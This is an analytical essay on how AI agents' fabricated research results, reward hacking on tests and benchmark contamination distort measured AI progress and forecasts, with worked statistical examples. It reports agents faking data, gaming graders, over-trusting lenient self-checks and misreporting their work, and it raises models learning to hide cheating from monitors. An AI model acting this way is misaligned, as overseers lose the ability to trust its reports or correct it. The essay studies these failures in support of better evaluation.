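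The nature of the work probably matters more than either. In MLR-Bench the agent faked results when it could not get real ones, and failed runs are common in open-ended research. By contrast, most programming requests are achievable, and the user can often see whether the program works. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is based on heavy use of AI agents for difficult work, often in long, unsupervised runs and on tasks whose results are hard to check. It suggests that such use makes overselling and related problems more common and easier to notice.

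The software around the model also seems to matter. AI Scientist starts from working code and fixed datasets, and FabScore found no made-up data in its papers. MLR-Agent has to build everything from scratch and had the highest rate. FARS divides the work among several agents. Chen and colleagues suggest these features as explanations, but the systems also used different models and studied different questions, so the comparison can't separate the causes.

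The effect of model age is easier to isolate, because *Into the Unknown* tested old and new models on the same problems with the same judge. Reported numbers contradicted the records in 14 of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers, in five of Opus 5.5's and in none of GPT-6 Astra's. These results call for caution because Astra was the judge, but the second judge, which passed twice as many papers, also ranked OpenAI's agents first. Lee and colleagues compared an agent's long runs with its short ones and found no sign that the longer runs produced more honest papers. Because newer models did better, the rates from 2025 probably overstate how often the best current agents report false results, although four of Astra's 15 papers still failed.

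### How many false results do checks catch?

An agent's review of its own work is the first check on its results, but a weak one. Lee and colleagues read the working records of 64 submissions and found 58 in which the agent had reviewed its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four methods at two settings, but its program for launching the runs included those methods at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the list of runs from the faulty launcher. The checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, even though four planned experiments were missing. Fable 5 kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

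Often, another language model reviews the paper next. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of review in *BadScientist*, using papers with no experiments behind them. GPT-5 wrote the papers using five tactics, separately and together, such as claiming a very large improvement or comparing the new method only with weak alternatives. Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored them. The researchers set the pass mark so that the models would accept about 32% of real submissions, matching the acceptance rate at a major conference. At that mark, the models accepted between 32% and 67% of the invented papers, depending on the tactics. At a slightly lower mark, they accepted between 49% and 82%.

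Jiang and colleagues give conflicting figures for the highest acceptance rate, 82% and 18%. The lower figure is in the abstract of the version that appeared at a conference in July 2026. It could reflect a stricter pass mark, or it could be a mistake, since 18% is also the share that the reviewers rejected when they accepted 82%. Because the conflict is unexplained, neither figure is a reliable basis for a forecast.

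The finding about detection is firmer, because both versions report accuracy barely above chance. Jiang and colleagues mixed 50 invented papers with 50 real ones and told the models only to look for fabrication. The models were right 45% to 57% of the time. o3 flagged the most papers, including 98% of the invented ones but also 84% of the real ones. Raising an integrity concern didn't reliably lower a paper's score, either. o3 still gave a passing score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had raised concerns about, depending on the tactics. When the researchers required an integrity check in the review, acceptance in the test rose from 28% to 44%.

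These reviewers were 2025 models that saw only the finished paper. Current models with access to the results files can catch more. For example, Opus 5.5 did better at catching numbers that had no source when Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested it.

BadScientist's papers were deliberate fakes, so they show how weak a check can be but don't measure how often agents cheat. The Agents4Science papers give a more natural test, because AI reviewers had assessed them for the conference. FabScore found 1,027 fabricated claims in 38 of these papers, and the AI reviewers had raised concerns about only 142 of them, or 14%. The reviewers caught about half of the cases with false data but only a tenth of those where the experiment differed from the code. Most reviews that caught something cited a contradiction within the paper, and only 4% cited a mismatch with the code.

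Fabricated claims made up 27% of the claims in the 54 submissions. Removing only the fabricated claims that the AI reviewers questioned would have lowered that share to 24%. Acceptance by the conference was also a weak filter. Of the accepted papers in the sample, 59% contained a fabrication, compared with 81% of the rejected ones, and with 27 papers in each group the difference could be due to chance.

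Luo and colleagues' AI auditor did considerably better when it had the agent's logs and code as well as the paper. The logs helped most with detecting selective reporting and badly chosen tests or metrics, since the paper rarely records what the agent tried and dropped. The code helped with detecting methods that the agent had programmed differently from its description. Even with both, the auditor was wrong about a quarter of the time. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code for AI-generated papers.

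People have the same difficulty when they see only the paper. In MLR-Bench, human experts spotted some fakes from implausible numbers, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should score about 0.5. The AI judges, which could read the code and logs, found more. *FARS* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and paired human expert reviews of the FARS system's papers with an audit of the source files.

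FabScore probably misses many fabrications. When it ran on Claude Code, it flagged 144 fabrications in 30 papers, and six human experts confirmed 142 of them. When it ran on a different coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, the experts confirmed 270 of its findings on the same papers and rejected 67. If both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the Claude Code version found at most 142 of 270 fabrications, or 53%. Chen and colleagues used that version for the full survey because it raised so few false alarms. Their figure of 21% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least by their own broad definition.

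### Errors that agents share

A company that can't check every result might have several agents repeat an experiment and trust the answer if they agree. This works well if the agents fail independently. If 10% of agents cheat, two independent agents will both cheat only 1% of the time.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating arises in teams of agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. They could instead submit correct code that failed it, or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the code had passed. In the first round, while the file was still empty, 33% cheated.

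Vaid traced that early difference to one line in the teams' instructions: code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same line, 30 of 68 cheated. A laboratory that gives all its agents the same instructions could therefore increase cheating among all of them at once, even if the agents had no contact with each other.

The agents' errors could become more closely linked if they see each other's work. From the second round on, the file in Vaid's experiment marked any code that passed the tests as accepted, including code written to cheat, so an agent could see that a teammate's cheat had worked. If the second agent in the earlier example saw the first one's work and had an even chance of copying its cheat, both would cheat 5% of the time instead of 1%.

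The same problem affects averages. Suppose each of n results is false with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ (zero if they are independent, one if they are always both true or both false). The variance of the false share is then

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If n results have a correlation of ρ, they give only as much information about the rate of false results as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With 256 results and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. Correlation makes the rate of false results much less predictable, though it doesn't raise the average. One team could have almost no false results while another has mostly false ones, so a forecaster would learn little about the second team from a small audit of the first.

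False claims also tend to cluster in the same papers. More than half of MLR-Agent's claims were fabricated, but no more than half of its papers contained any fabrication, so nearly all the claims in the affected papers must have been false. This could happen if a single faked experiment supplies most of a paper's numbers. Clustering also makes these papers easier to catch, because an auditor who checks a few random claims will probably find a false one.

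Vaid's experiments made cheating easy and measured test gaming in programming, so the rates may not carry over to written research reports.

### Supervised work inside laboratories

None of these studies sampled the research that AI companies do with their own agents, and there are good reasons to expect false results to be less of a problem there. A company's researchers know the subject, can read the logs and can rerun any surprising experiment. The company also loses money if it scales up a training method that doesn't work, so it has a reason to check results. In the benchmarks, agents mostly work unsupervised from start to finish, and several benchmarks used models that no leading company would now choose for research.

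Some evidence supports this view. The rate of severe overselling was 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions and 1.8% in the public ones, which is consistent with expert users setting clearer tasks and noticing problems sooner. But the two groups may also have used different models for different work, so supervision may not be the cause. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases of agents overstepping their instructions or deceiving their users, some of them from METR's own evaluations. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case.

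That conclusion depends on someone monitoring the agents. METR found that in five of the incidents, the agent had taken steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The work that matters most to forecasts of AI progress is also hard, open-ended and slow to check, so it resembles the research benchmarks more than the average programming session. In InnovationEval, two strong models inflated their results on a realistic AI research problem, and OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-5.6 sometimes fabricated research results. The Agents4Science papers contained false material despite human involvement, although the people who helped may have checked less carefully than a company's staff would.

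*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes fabrications that its author caught while preparing the paper with help from Claude Fable 5. The model presented accurate tables from the results files alongside three unsupported claims about how the study worked. The author noticed that the model's account was inconsistent, distrusted its assurances and went back to the source documents. Fable 5 then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." Catching the claims took a user who knew the study well enough to see the inconsistency. Users learn only of the false claims they catch, so a laboratory can't estimate how many it misses from its staff's experience alone. It would have to audit a random sample of results that nobody had doubted.

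## How an inflated result changes a forecast

The same exaggerated result can shift one forecast by more than a year and barely change another, depending on where it enters each forecast. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is the clearest real example.

### Three scores for one model

METR ran OpenAI's model on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, each amounting to a different guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

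| Treatment of gamed runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | Implied guess about honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | They would all have failed |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | They would have gone about as well as the honest runs |
| Count as successes | Above 270 hours | None given | They would all have succeeded |

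METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The lowest depends heavily on which gamed runs METR caught and how it scored them. The highest is far outside the range that the tasks can measure. The middle estimate has a very wide interval because leaving out the gamed runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR also thinks that the instructions in its agent software and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different setup might have produced different figures.

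The usual rule may well understate what the model can do, because a model that extracts the expected answer from hidden source code might have been able to write the program itself. The 11.3-hour figure is about right if GPT-5.6 Sol cheated only after an honest attempt had stalled, but too low if it took any shortcut it found, including on tasks within its ability. Rerunning the same tasks with the loopholes closed would distinguish these cases.

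METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That is a reasonable basis for a safety judgement, but a forecaster can't cite the judgement as new evidence that the trend is continuing, because METR used the trend to reach it.

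METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse things too. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Better concealment would also distort the chart. Undetected cheating counts as success, so a model that only got better at hiding it would appear to have become far more capable.

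### Why a few runs move the score so far

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is surprisingly large for a change in the scoring of some runs. It comes from the curve that METR fits to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The slope β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. False successes on long tasks make β smaller, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line much further out.

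A hypothetical model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks. Its log-odds of success fall from 2.20 to −0.41 over four doublings of task length, so the slope β is 0.65 and the time horizon is about 10 hours. If undetected cheating raises its success rate on the 16-hour tasks to 75%, the log-odds for those tasks rise to 1.10. β then drops to 0.27 and the time horizon becomes 256 hours, although no task was longer than 16 hours.

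A few false successes are enough to change a forecast, because benchmarks contain few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discussed, and noted that one or two extra successes there would raise the time horizon significantly. A loophole in a task is also present every time the task is run, so a model that can find it once may find it in all six of METR's runs.

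One defence is to assume that success falls off with task length at the same rate for every model. Nguyen and Fithian compared this version, which METR had also tried, with METR's original method on 12 measures of how well each predicted results not used to fit it. The shared slope did better on 11. It also limits the distortion from cheating, because one model's false successes can shift its curve but can hardly flatten it. In the example above, holding β at 0.65 reduces the time horizon from 256 hours to 36, which is still more than three times the figure without cheating.

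### Constant and growing inflation

An error in one model's time horizon affects a forecast by distorting the trend. Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's trend in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year.

Suppose the true doubling time is 3.6 months and reported time horizons are always k times too long. The trend line is then log₂(k) doublings too high, so it reaches every milestone 3.6 × log₂(k) months too early. With k = 2, every forecast date is 3.6 months too early, however far away the milestone is. The error doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, because multiplying every time horizon by the same factor leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

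By the same conversion, the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest and highest scores equals about 16 months of progress. The measurement uncertainty is also large, since the interval from 5 to 40 hours covers three doublings, or 11 months. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed that its measurement of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, really was "extremely noisy".

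METR's chart may already contain a roughly constant error unrelated to cheating. ErnestScribbler examined the human completion times behind it. METR treats these times as exact, although it often has only a few successful attempts per task. If the workers METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical, by as much as individual workers differ from one another, every time horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That would move forecast dates by more than four months but hardly change the doubling time. METR also ignores the attempts in which the human failed. Including them would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%, so leaving them out makes forecasts slightly too late.

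A constant error does even less harm if the forecaster's target contains it too. A forecaster who has used a model with a reported time horizon of 20 hours, and found it nowhere near able to replace a programmer, will set the threshold for replacing programmers well above 20 hours. If all reported time horizons are twice the true ones, the threshold will also be twice as high as it should be, and the errors will cancel.

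Inflation that grows is worse. Suppose the true time horizon doubles every T months and the inflation factor itself doubles every G months. The reported figure is the product of the two, so their growth rates add:

1 / (measured doubling time) = 1/T + 1/G.

With T = 3.6 months and G = 24 months, the measured doubling time is 3.1 months. After two years, reported time horizons are twice the true ones and appear to be growing faster than they are. A milestone four doublings away will take 14.4 months to reach, but the forecaster sees only three doublings left, at 3.1 months each, and predicts 9.4 months. For a milestone ten doublings away, the forecast is almost eight months early. The error grows with the distance to the milestone, whereas inflation by a constant factor of 2 would make the forecast at most 3.6 months early.

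The same formula can test whether cheating explains why the trend got steeper. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate as a doubling every seven months. If ability were still growing at that rate and the rest of the measured growth were false, the inflation factor would have to double every 7.4 months and would exceed nine after two years. All of that inflation would have to come from cheating METR missed, since METR counts the cheating it catches as failure. Epoch AI also found a speed-up in its separate mathematics index. Undetected cheating could explain part of the faster trend, but it is an implausible explanation for all of it.

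There is little direct evidence on whether inflation is growing. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, a news item by Smith that its site labels as AI-generated, gives GPT-5.4 a time horizon of 5.7 hours if gamed runs count as failures and 13 hours if they count as successes. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, compared with at least 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later. Two models from one company are too few to show a trend, and these ratios measure cheating that METR caught, whereas a forecast would be distorted by growth in cheating that nobody catches.

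Checking old forecasts against the same chart won't reveal the problem. If inflation continues at a steady pace, the reported time horizon reaches each level when the forecaster said it would, and the forecaster looks well calibrated. Only a comparison with something outside the benchmark can reveal the error. Naam found two gaps between projections and companies' internal figures. The smaller gap, a factor of 33, equals 18 months of growth on the current trend, and the gap with OpenAI's figures grew between June and October 2026. Growing inflation would produce this pattern, but so would slower progress on messy work than on tidy test tasks, which is closer to Naam's own explanation.

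### One false point on a trend line

So far the inflation has affected every model, but a single false score can also distort a forecast considerably if it belongs to the newest one. Suppose a chart has eight models, released three months apart, with time horizons that double exactly every 3.6 months, from 12 minutes for the oldest to 11.3 hours for the newest. Now replace the 11.3 hours with 270 hours, as if METR had missed all of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. METR published no such chart, but the example can show how the error would change an ordinary straight-line fit.

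1. Take the base-2 logarithm of each time horizon, so that one unit is one doubling. The honest line rises by 1/3.6 = 0.278 units a month. The false score lifts the last point from 3.50 to 8.08, or by 4.58 units.
2. Find the new slope. The slope of a least-squares line is Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)², where x is a model's release date in months, y is its logarithm, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The dates run from 0 to 21, with an average of 10.5, and the bottom of the fraction is 378. Lifting the last point therefore adds 10.5 × 4.58 / 378 = 0.127 to the slope.
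3. Convert the slope back into a doubling time. The new slope is 0.405, and 1/0.405 is about 2.5 months.
4. Find where the new line stands at the newest model's release. It has risen from 3.50 to 5.41, which corresponds to 42 hours.
5. Extend both lines to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, which is 7.38 on the logarithmic scale. The honest line takes (7.38 − 3.50) / 0.278 = 14 months to get there. The distorted one takes (7.38 − 5.41) / 0.405, or about 5 months.

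One false score has brought the milestone forward by nine months. About seven of those come from the higher starting point and two from the steeper slope, although for a more distant milestone the slope would matter more. (A forecaster who ignored the line and looked only at the newest score would conclude that AI had already passed 167 hours, so fitting a line at least softens the error.)

The false score makes progress look faster because it belongs to the newest model. The same exaggeration for a model near the middle of the chart would raise the trend line but barely change its slope. For the oldest model, it would make progress look slower, with a doubling time of 6.6 months. Unfortunately, the newest models also have the fewest tasks long enough to test them.

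A single new result can change a real forecast, as it did when Cotra revised hers after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. METR's time horizon estimate was more than double the one for Opus 4.5, which had been released about ten weeks earlier. Cotra did not take the estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Nobody has suggested that this score was false, and the revision may have been right, but a false score could have prompted the same revision.

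Robust fitting is one remedy. The Theil–Sen method, for example, draws a line between every pair of points and takes the median of the slopes. Eight models make 28 pairs, and only seven of those include the false score, so the median is still exactly one doubling every 3.6 months. This protection fails if several recent scores are inflated. If the last three are all inflated by the same factor of 24, Theil–Sen gives a doubling time of 1.9 months, barely better than the 1.8 months from ordinary least squares.

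Robust methods also have a drawback: they treat a real jump as an error until results from more models confirm it. The speed-up that came with reasoning models began with a one-off improvement, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before, and a forecaster using Theil–Sen would have been slow to notice. *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar case. METR had mentioned early on that doublings might have sped up to one every three to five months, but it had data from only six models. An update that added long tasks and removed some flawed ones then produced a much faster trend than the old estimate.

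A simpler precaution is to refit the line with each point left out in turn. Epoch AI does something like this to see whether its choice of curve depends on any single observation. In the example, dropping any one of the first seven models leaves a doubling time between 2.2 and 2.5 months, while dropping the eighth returns it to 3.6 months. The forecaster then knows to investigate the eighth score before publishing, although the test doesn't prove that score wrong.

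Waiting for more models helps too. If four more arrive over the next year with genuine scores on the original trend, the fitted doubling time recovers from 2.5 to 3.4 months. But this assumes the forecaster plots them all. Many charts show only models that beat every earlier one, as does one of the four versions of the data that Epoch AI analysed. Such a chart omits a score that is too low, but it keeps one that is too high and leaves out any later genuine scores below it. After a false score of 270, the next five models would all fall short of the record, and the correction would not begin for 18 months. Epoch AI's conclusions held in all four versions, including one that used the companies' main releases whether or not they set a record.

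### Inflation in a capability index

A capability index combines many benchmarks, so it should be harder to distort with one false score. Epoch AI gives a formula for the mathematics index that it built on the same scale as its broader one, the ECI. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The more ability exceeds difficulty, the closer the chance gets to 100%.

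Suppose the formula is applied to ten whole benchmarks, each with a = 1 and a difficulty equal to the model's ability, so the model's honest score on each is 50%. If the model games one of them and scores 90%, its average rises to 54%, and the ability that best fits its ten scores rises by ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16. Gaming all ten in the same way would raise its estimated ability by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, almost fourteen times as much.

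With 41 benchmarks, as many as the ECI draws on, one false score would add only 0.04. But a model may not have been tested on every benchmark in an index, and with only three scores, the same false score would add 0.55. A false score therefore distorts an index most for a model with few results, which is often the newest model and the one forecasters most want to assess.

Adding benchmarks doesn't correct a bias that affects them all. Averaging works when some scores are too high and others too low, or when most are right. An agent that looks for loopholes wherever a program grades its work will inflate all its scores on such benchmarks, and another benchmark of the same kind would repeat the error while making the average look more precise.

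The effect also depends on which models share the bias. If every model gains equally from a flaw in one benchmark, the statistical method rates that benchmark as easier, and the models' estimated abilities don't change much. If every model's ability is overstated by the same amount on every benchmark, the gaps between models stay the same. The error then disappears, because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing the scores of two particular models. The bias is harmful when it runs across benchmarks and is stronger in newer models, because it then looks the same as progress in the scores.

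An error in the index can then spread to forecasts about task length. Naam describes projections that convert a model's ECI score into a METR-style time horizon. The size of the resulting error depends on how task difficulty changes with length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so in that range a slight overestimate of ability can make the estimated time horizon several times too long. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of length, so for current models a given error in ability would multiply the estimated time horizon by a roughly constant factor.

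### How far to believe an agent's claim

Not every result enters a forecast as a point on a chart. When an agent reports that a new training method works, a forecaster has to decide how much to believe it, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose that one in five ideas of this kind really works, and that when an idea works the agent reports success 90% of the time. If f is the chance that it reports success when the idea has failed, then

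P(works, given a reported success) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f).

| Share of failures that the agent reports as successes (f) | Chance that a reported success is real |
|---|---|
| 5% | 82% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 22% |

If the agent reports success on only 5% of ideas that fail, its report is strong evidence and raises the forecaster's belief that the idea works from 20% to 82%. If the rate is 80%, the agent reports success nearly as often when an idea fails as when it works, so belief should rise only to 22%. The high rate does little harm if the forecaster knows about it, but a forecaster who assumes 5% will end up at 82% instead of 22%.

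If a forecaster can't tell which of the two kinds of agent wrote the report, and thought them equally likely before reading it, the right estimate is 35%. A simple average of the estimates for the two agents gives 52%, which is too high because the unreliable agent reports success far more often. A reported success is therefore evidence that the unreliable agent wrote the report.

Published rates of false results rarely give f directly, because most researchers count false reports as a share of all tasks or papers rather than of failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports one such figure from OpenAI. In about one in 400 coding tasks from its employees' real work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, a category that includes making up research results. Suppose, pessimistically, that all of these were false claims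 of success. If the agent had failed one task in 20, f would be 5%, but if it had failed only one in 100, f would be 25%. So the same rate could come from a fairly trustworthy agent or a rather unreliable one, depending on how hard the tasks were.

Mistakes about f add up when agents test many ideas. Out of 100 ideas, 20 work and the agent reports 18 of those as successes. If f is 80%, it also reports 64 of the 80 failures as successes, which makes 82 reported successes. A forecaster who believes that f is 5% and applies Bayes' rule to each report separately will estimate that 67 of the laboratory's reported successes are real, when only 18 are. If this continues for many months, the forecaster will greatly overestimate how fast training methods are improving.

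If f is 5%, 100 ideas should produce about 22 reported successes, so 82 would mean that one of the forecaster's assumptions is wrong. It could be the value of f, or it could be the assumption that only one idea in five works. A forecaster who already expects AI to be getting better at research could attribute the extra successes to that improvement instead of suspecting the agent.

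## What benchmark contamination did to measures of AI progress

For years, people tracked AI progress with test scores that overstated what models could do, even without agents reporting false results. The usual cause was contamination, meaning the model had access to a test's questions or answers during training or while taking the test. Contamination is the closest precedent for the worry about agents' false results, because in several cases someone later measured the error.

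Most contamination is probably accidental. Benchmark makers publish their questions, and companies then train models on web text that includes them. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for indirect evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a check on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time. That would be surprising if it had never seen the questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. Some do disclose it, including Anthropic, whose *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 notes that contamination may have inflated the model's score of 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition.

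Agents with web access can also find the answers during the test, which *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) calls search-time contamination. A developer can inflate a score without exposing the model to any answers, by testing many versions and publishing the best result.

### Old questions and new ones

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that became a standard test of reasoning. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suspected that some models had learned the test. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without using AI, and kept them private. The new set, GSM1k, was no harder for people, who solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. When asked to pick out the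 one new problem among four old ones, people were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

| Model | Old problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% |

The models whose scores dropped were mostly small. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop of the 63 models, but the largest of 63 differences is probably partly due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues changed the format of the instructions, Yi-6B-Chat's drop shrank from 8.0 points to 5.8, and Phi-2's shrank from 6.3 to 3.4. Even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen.

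The strongest models' scores hardly dropped. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the old problems gave them no advantage. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no sign of an advantage on the old problems, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

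A chart of the best score each year would therefore have looked much the same with the new problems, but comparisons between models would have changed. Math-Shepherd trailed GPT-4 by 8.5 points on the old problems and 16.9 on the new ones, and the gap also nearly doubled with the other instruction format. A forecaster who used GSM8k to estimate how quickly small, cheap models catch up with large ones could have been badly wrong.

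### Reworded questions

This reassuring result about the strongest models depends on fresh questions being a fair test, which now looks less certain. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish that data. They looked for items that teach a model how to solve a test problem but use different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python. Developers' usual filters look for matching text, so they miss nearly all of this. All the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. (The search also turned up ordinary contamination. One of Olmo 3's training sets contained at least 49.5% of a logic test word for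 word, although the Olmo team had filtered the data and used that test to report the model's ability.)

The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Its accuracy barely changed on a different test of similar reasoning. The model had apparently become better at MuSR questions without becoming better at reasoning.

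If GSM8k scores contained inflation of this kind, GSM1k would not have revealed it. GSM1k's questions were modelled on examples from GSM8k, so scores on them would be inflated too. GPT-4o's tiny drop on GSM1k is therefore good evidence that it had not simply memorised the GSM8k questions, but weaker evidence that its score measured general mathematical ability.

How much of this happens in practice is unclear. When Spiesberger and colleagues mixed in reworded questions at the rate they estimated for real training data, 4 items in 10,000, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. But they had found no MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched, so the result shows what such contamination would do to MuSR scores, not how much any published score was inflated. The effect also varied between benchmarks. The comparison test was also poor. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing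 would give about 24%, so the test might have missed a real improvement.

Soft contamination could distort the trend in benchmark scores as well as their level. Training datasets have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020, and a larger dataset will contain more near-copies of any given test unless filtering improves to match. Spiesberger and colleagues hypothesise that this explains part of the rise in reasoning scores. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) likewise argues that contamination makes the apparent rate of progress diverge from the real one. Growing inflation would damage a forecast more than constant inflation, but measuring it would require training data from several generations of leading models, which their developers keep private.

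### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score they liked. In data from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. To test how much this practice could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger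 model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the 17-point gap between them is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it picks the best of many scores. The more serious disagreement is about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues, using simulations, report about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores in the simulation themselves, and estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

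The margins of error allow a rough check. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 equally good versions would on average come out two standard deviations too high, or about 22 points. With more votes the margins shrink and so does the gain, so LMArena's figure is plausible for a well-tested model. Either way, luck would turn an even contest into one that the model seems to win 52% or 53% of the time, which can move it several places up a crowded leaderboard but is small compared with years of progress. (Neither side is disinterested. The study's lead authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own site.)

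Votes that arrive after a release gradually remove the luck from a model's score, but they can't fix a score that belongs to a different model. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was an "experimental" version that ranked second. When the official version came out, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies that had won the votes, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules. After the study, it also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

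Private testing probably affected the level of scores more than their long-run trend because, as with lucky reruns, most of the gain comes from the first few versions tested. Scores would rise faster than ability while the practice spread, and afterwards overstate ability by a roughly constant amount. The study's sample covers only three months, so it can't show when the practice began.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

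OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier programming test. It has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Developers of leading models soon began to report their scores on it routinely. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which affect scores in opposite directions.

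Many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Usually the hidden tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. The flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so even an excellent programmer would struggle to score much above 84%.

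The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the description, for some of the problems.

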